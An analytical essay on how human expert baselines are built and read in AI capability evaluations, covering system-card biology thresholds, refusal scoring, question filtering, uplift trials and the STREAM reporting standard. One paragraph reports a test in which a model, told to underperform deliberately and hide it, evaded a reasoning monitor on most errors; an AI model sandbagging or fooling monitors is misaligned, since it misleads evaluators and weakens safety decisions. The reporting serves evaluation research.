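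A fixed collection of documents, as in MADQA, avoids most of these problems, because both sides search the same unchanging pages and the answer key isn't among them. But it doesn't test whether a solver can choose between good and bad sources on the open web. To test that, researchers should have the experts and the agent take the test within a few days of each other, and save the pages each side opens. If a new model is tested a year later, researchers can ask a few new experts of similar ability to answer a sample of the questions. A clear change in the human score would suggest that the old baseline no longer applies.

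## What a score above or below the baseline shows

Suppose the yeast agent scores 62% and a group of biologists with the same search tools averages 45%. People might draw any of four conclusions, each stronger than the last.

| Claim | What must be true besides the score |
|---|---|
| The agent beat these people on these questions | The answer key is right, the same scoring rules apply to both sides, and the gap is larger than chance differences between the agent's runs |
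| The agent performs at expert level on this kind of task | The biologists are typical experts who did their best, and the questions are a fair sample of such tasks |
| The agent could do the biologists' work | The test covers what matters in the job, and the agent stays reliable over weeks |
| The agent gives a novice expert ability | Novices can ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the advice |

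### Expert thresholds in system cards

A system card is a report that an AI company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra compares the model with experts on four biology tests. The model refuses to answer some questions for safety reasons, so OpenAI also gives a score that counts every refusal as correct.

| Test | Reference level | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
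|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 80th percentile, 36 virologists | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published laboratory procedures | 80th percentile, 19 scientists | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge rarely written down | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished laboratory procedures | 80th percentile, 12 scientists | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

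The model passes three of the four thresholds if refusals count as correct. OpenAI therefore applies the safeguards for its "High" risk level as a precaution.

Anthropic uses the same virology test in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Its threshold is the experts' average score of 22.1%, nine points below OpenAI's. The model scored 58%, which is above both thresholds, but a model that scored 27% would be above Anthropic's threshold and below OpenAI's.

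Anthropic sets two higher thresholds for a test of predicting how well RNA sequences perform and designing better ones, namely the 75th percentile and the best score among 57 people who have taken the test since 2018. These people had at most two to three hours. The model had up to two hours of tool run time, a GPU, standard scientific software and one million tokens. Its average score passed the first threshold on both parts of the test, and one of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best person. Anthropic concludes that the model matches the top performers in the US labour market on such tasks. This conclusion is generous, because the second threshold requires the model's average, not its best attempt, to exceed the best person's score.

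### Beating these people on these questions

The first claim is close to a plain observation because it doesn't depend on whether the people are typical or the questions representative, but it can depend on the scoring rules. On OpenAI's test of hands-on knowledge, the two scores are consistent with 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers out of 60. The model is 17 points below the experts if refusals count as wrong and 10 points above them if refusals count as right. Leaving out the refused questions gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, also above the threshold. That figure would be too high if the model tends to refuse the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

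The claim also has to specify which people the model was compared with and which scaffold it used. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model beat a human efficiency baseline on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". According to the news site R&D World, the baseline was the median person, and the model used the scaffold that preserves its reasoning. It needed 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. The model with this scaffold was well ahead of the median tester, but "human parity" leaves out both the scaffold and which humans it matched.

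### Performing at expert level

The virology result is good evidence for the second claim. GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points above the experts' average and 25 points above their 78th percentile, which OpenAI rounded to get its threshold. Better pay or another hour might have raised the experts' scores, but probably not by that much. Many other comparisons are less convincing. On ABC-Bench, for instance, the median biologist probably scored zero on one task, so beating the median on that task showed little about a model's ability.

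The virology test's scoring exaggerates the difference in skill between the experts and the model. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the solver gets credit only for picking exactly the true ones. If a question has seven statements and a solver judges each correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of full credit is *q*⁷. The expert average of 22.1% then corresponds to judging about 81% of statements correctly, and the model's 55.78% to about 92%. The model is still clearly ahead, but by less than the two-and-a-half-fold difference in scores suggests.

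The other main premise is that the questions are a fair sample of the task. Many benchmark makers deliberately choose unrepresentative questions to keep their tests difficult. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried candidate questions on leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly. They describe the models' low accuracy on the final 2,500 questions as a significant gap from expert-level academic performance. But any model used as a filter will score poorly on the remaining questions, however able it is.

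Filtering makes the questions harder for people too, but usually not by as much. On MADQA, people and the best agent had the same total score. If the benchmark had kept only the 87 questions that this agent missed, people would have scored 62% and the agent zero. Keeping only the 86 questions that people missed would have produced almost the reverse.

The effect fades as new models appear. A new model that is no better than the old ones but makes different mistakes will score higher than they did, so some of the early rise in scores isn't real progress.

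Filtering also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong and the question stays in. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong key and a model answers 60% of the other 950 correctly. The filter leaves 380 sound questions and 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 12%. Expert review can remove some of the faulty questions, and Phan and colleagues used two rounds of it.

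A high score on a filtered test is still just as impressive. Phan and colleagues write that such a score would suggest expert-level ability on closed-ended academic questions, which is a careful version of the second claim.

### Doing the experts' work

Anthropic's experience is evidence against inferring the third claim from test scores. Recent models have beaten the highest human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the company no longer relies on those tests and did not run them for Mythos 5.1. Its staff used the model extensively in their own work before release and found that it was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones.

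Employers use short tests to predict how well people will do a job. Anthropic's description of the RNA test refers to "human candidates", which suggests that it began as a hiring exercise. Someone who does well on it probably also has related skills that it doesn't measure, such as choosing a worthwhile experiment or doubting a result that looks too good, because these skills tend to go together in people, though they may not in a model. Mythos 5.1 did very well on the RNA test, yet Anthropic's reviewers found that it rarely had original ideas, made overoptimistic plans and failed to challenge weak questions.

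The case for the third claim is that Anthropic's standard is very demanding, because the model would have to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model could take over a large part of the work and still fall far short of the standard. The judgement also rests on the impressions of Anthropic's own staff, which outsiders can't check as they could a test score. But a company's staff can see failures in daily work that no benchmark covers, so their judgement is better evidence about jobs than a test of isolated tasks.

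### Giving a novice expert ability

The fourth claim is about a person using the model, so the model's score is only indirect evidence for it. A model that scores below experts may still help a novice a great deal, and one that scores above them may help little if the novice can't tell when it is wrong. Suppose a yeast project involves ten decisions and the model gives the right advice on 90% of them. A novice who accepts all of the advice gets all ten decisions right about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A biologist who catches and corrects half of the model's mistakes gets all ten right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

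Anthropic's testers found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 more often caught its mistakes, such as quantities wrong by a factor of ten, while other users carried them forward. Fellows with a science background also had to use their own knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers.

An uplift trial tests the claim more directly by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports such a trial in virology. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for participants using the model as an agent. The gain is large, but participants with Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Opus 4.6. To show expert ability, the trial would also need experts doing the same task without the model.

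Another exercise compared specialists with generalists. Five biologists with doctorates or similar training, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team outscored one of the two specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

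Anthropic accepts the organisers' interpretation that generalists largely overcame their lack of specialist knowledge. But every team had the model, so the results don't show how far apart the two groups would have been without it. The generalists were also trained microbiologists, so the exercise supports the claim that a model can help one kind of expert do another's work, but not the much stronger claim that it can turn a novice into an expert.

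### Scores below the baseline

A score below the baseline is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because poor instructions, a poor scaffold or refusals can also lower the score. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what its models can do. The conclusion can also change from one test to another. In OpenAI's two tests of laboratory procedures, GPT-6 Astra scored below the experts on well-known published procedures but above them on unpublished ones, which should be harder for a model to know about. The two tests used different experts and different kinds of question, which may explain the contrast better than any gap in the model's knowledge.

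A very low score can indicate a problem with the test. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, GPT-6 Astra had to identify which of five candidates would bind to a target, but OpenAI didn't tell it that exactly one would. It scored 0.0%, while someone who knew this and guessed at random would average 20%. The model presumably handled the unknown number of right answers badly, so its score is poor evidence of its ability in biology. OpenAI is retiring the test.

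Evaluators making a safety decision also need to know that the model was trying. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. OpenAI doubts that it could reliably catch a model that underperformed without being told to, though these results don't show that GPT-6 Astra does so.

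### Which way the errors push

Many flaws shift a baseline in a predictable direction. The table applies to baselines meant to represent typical experts working under normal conditions.

| Design choice | Effect on the baseline | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weak incentives | Lowers it | Overstates the model |
| Unfamiliar tools | Lowers it | Overstates the model |
| Short time limit | Lowers it | Overstates the model |
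| Best expert as the reference | Raises it | Understates the model |
| Question authors as baseliners | Raises it | Understates the model |
| Experts secretly using AI | Usually raises it | Understates the model |
| Only questions that models failed | Lowers it somewhat | Understates the model, whose score falls further |

Knowing which side a flaw favors is often enough to interpret a result. In OfficeQA Pro, for example, the agents beat people who had helped build the test, which should have favored the people. Flaws that favor opposite sides are harder to deal with because nobody knows whether they cancel out.

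An error in the baseline can matter little for one decision and a lot for another. If the baseline is too low, the model looks better than it is, and a company may replace good biologists with a worse agent, while an AI developer only adds safeguards too early. If the baseline is too high, the company misses some savings, but the developer could release a dangerous model without safeguards.

A simple calculation shows how far apart the two standards of evidence can be. Let *p* be the probability that the model really has the ability. Acting on that belief is worthwhile if:

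*p* > cost of acting wrongly ÷ (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly doing nothing)

Suppose adding unnecessary safeguards causes a loss of 1 unit and omitting necessary ones causes a loss of 99. The developer should then add safeguards if *p* is above 1%. If replacing the biologists with an inadequate agent causes a loss of 3 units and keeping them unnecessarily causes a loss of 1, the company should replace them only if *p* is above 75%. If test results put *p* at 40%, the developer should add the safeguards and the company should keep the biologists.

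OpenAI followed this reasoning when it launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, treating the model as High risk in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it met the definition. Counting refusals as correct answers is similarly cautious. The resulting 90% on the test of hands-on knowledge is a sensible figure for a safety decision but would be misleading in an advertisement.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

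Readers can work out the direction of these errors only if they know how the experts took the test. STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has three criteria for human baselines. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for meeting it in full. The last column applies these criteria to the four biology tests in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra.

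| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit | GPT-6 Astra card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the experts were | Number, field, and education or experience | How they were recruited, and any likely bias | Numbers for three tests, with partial details of qualifications; no recruitment |
| How they scored | A suitable summary score | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and differences from the model's test | A score for every test; no uncertainty |
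| How they worked | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives and typical time spent | Nothing |

On a strict reading, each test earns half a point for the scores and nothing for working conditions. Three nearly earn another half point for describing the experts. The fourth, on hands-on knowledge, doesn't state how many experts there were or what qualifications they had.

The most serious gap is the missing description of the experts' working conditions. Readers can't tell whether the experts could search the web, and the descriptions of these four tests don't make clear whether the model could. The experts and the model may each have worked open-book or closed-book. Some of the details may be in the papers that introduced the tests, but STREAM gives no credit for information published elsewhere, because readers should find the evidence in one place.

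Anthropic's RNA test is better documented. The card gives the number of people, where they came from and their time limit, but not what software they had. For the virology threshold, it gives only the experts' average.

If there is no human baseline, STREAM calls for the reason and another way to interpret the score. Anthropic has no human results for a test of virus shells and compares its model with a specialised protein model instead. OpenAI set thresholds for the highest risk level on three new tests, partly using a survey of 14 outside experts. These thresholds reflect opinions about what score would be worrying, so passing one would not mean the model had beaten experts.

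STREAM also asks companies to state which scores would count for or against a dangerous ability, and whether they decided this before running the test. A company that waits until afterwards to choose between the mean and the 80th percentile can pick whichever suits it. But STREAM grades only the reporting, so a company could earn every point by describing a badly designed baseline in full detail.

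### When a baseline is out of date

A baseline needs to be rerun if the test changes. When OpenAI turned multiple-choice questions about published procedures into open-ended ones, it had 19 scientists answer the new version. Even small changes can matter. When Anthropic recently updated its software for the virology test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. This hardly matters here because the expert average, 0.221, is far below both models' scores. If the experts had averaged 0.57, the update would have changed which model was ahead of them.

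Experts' normal tools also change. The 57 people in the RNA baseline took the test from 2018 onward, and early participants had older software for modelling sequences, so their scores may understate what similar people could do now. Comparing early and recent participants would show whether this matters, although the kind of people taking the test may have changed too. A company that wants to know whether an agent outperforms today's biologists should consider whether those biologists now work with AI.

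Checking an old baseline with only a few new experts will miss moderate changes. If the choice of experts gives each group's average a standard error of 4 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points, and only a change of more than about 11 points would stand out from chance. Rerunning the full baseline is worthwhile if a smaller change could reverse the conclusion.

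Running the expert baseline again doesn't help if models already score far above the experts. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four biology tests because models may be close to the highest scores the tests can measure. Recruiting more experts would only make the baseline more precise on a test that no longer distinguishes between models, so the money is better spent on harder tasks and a new group of experts to try them.
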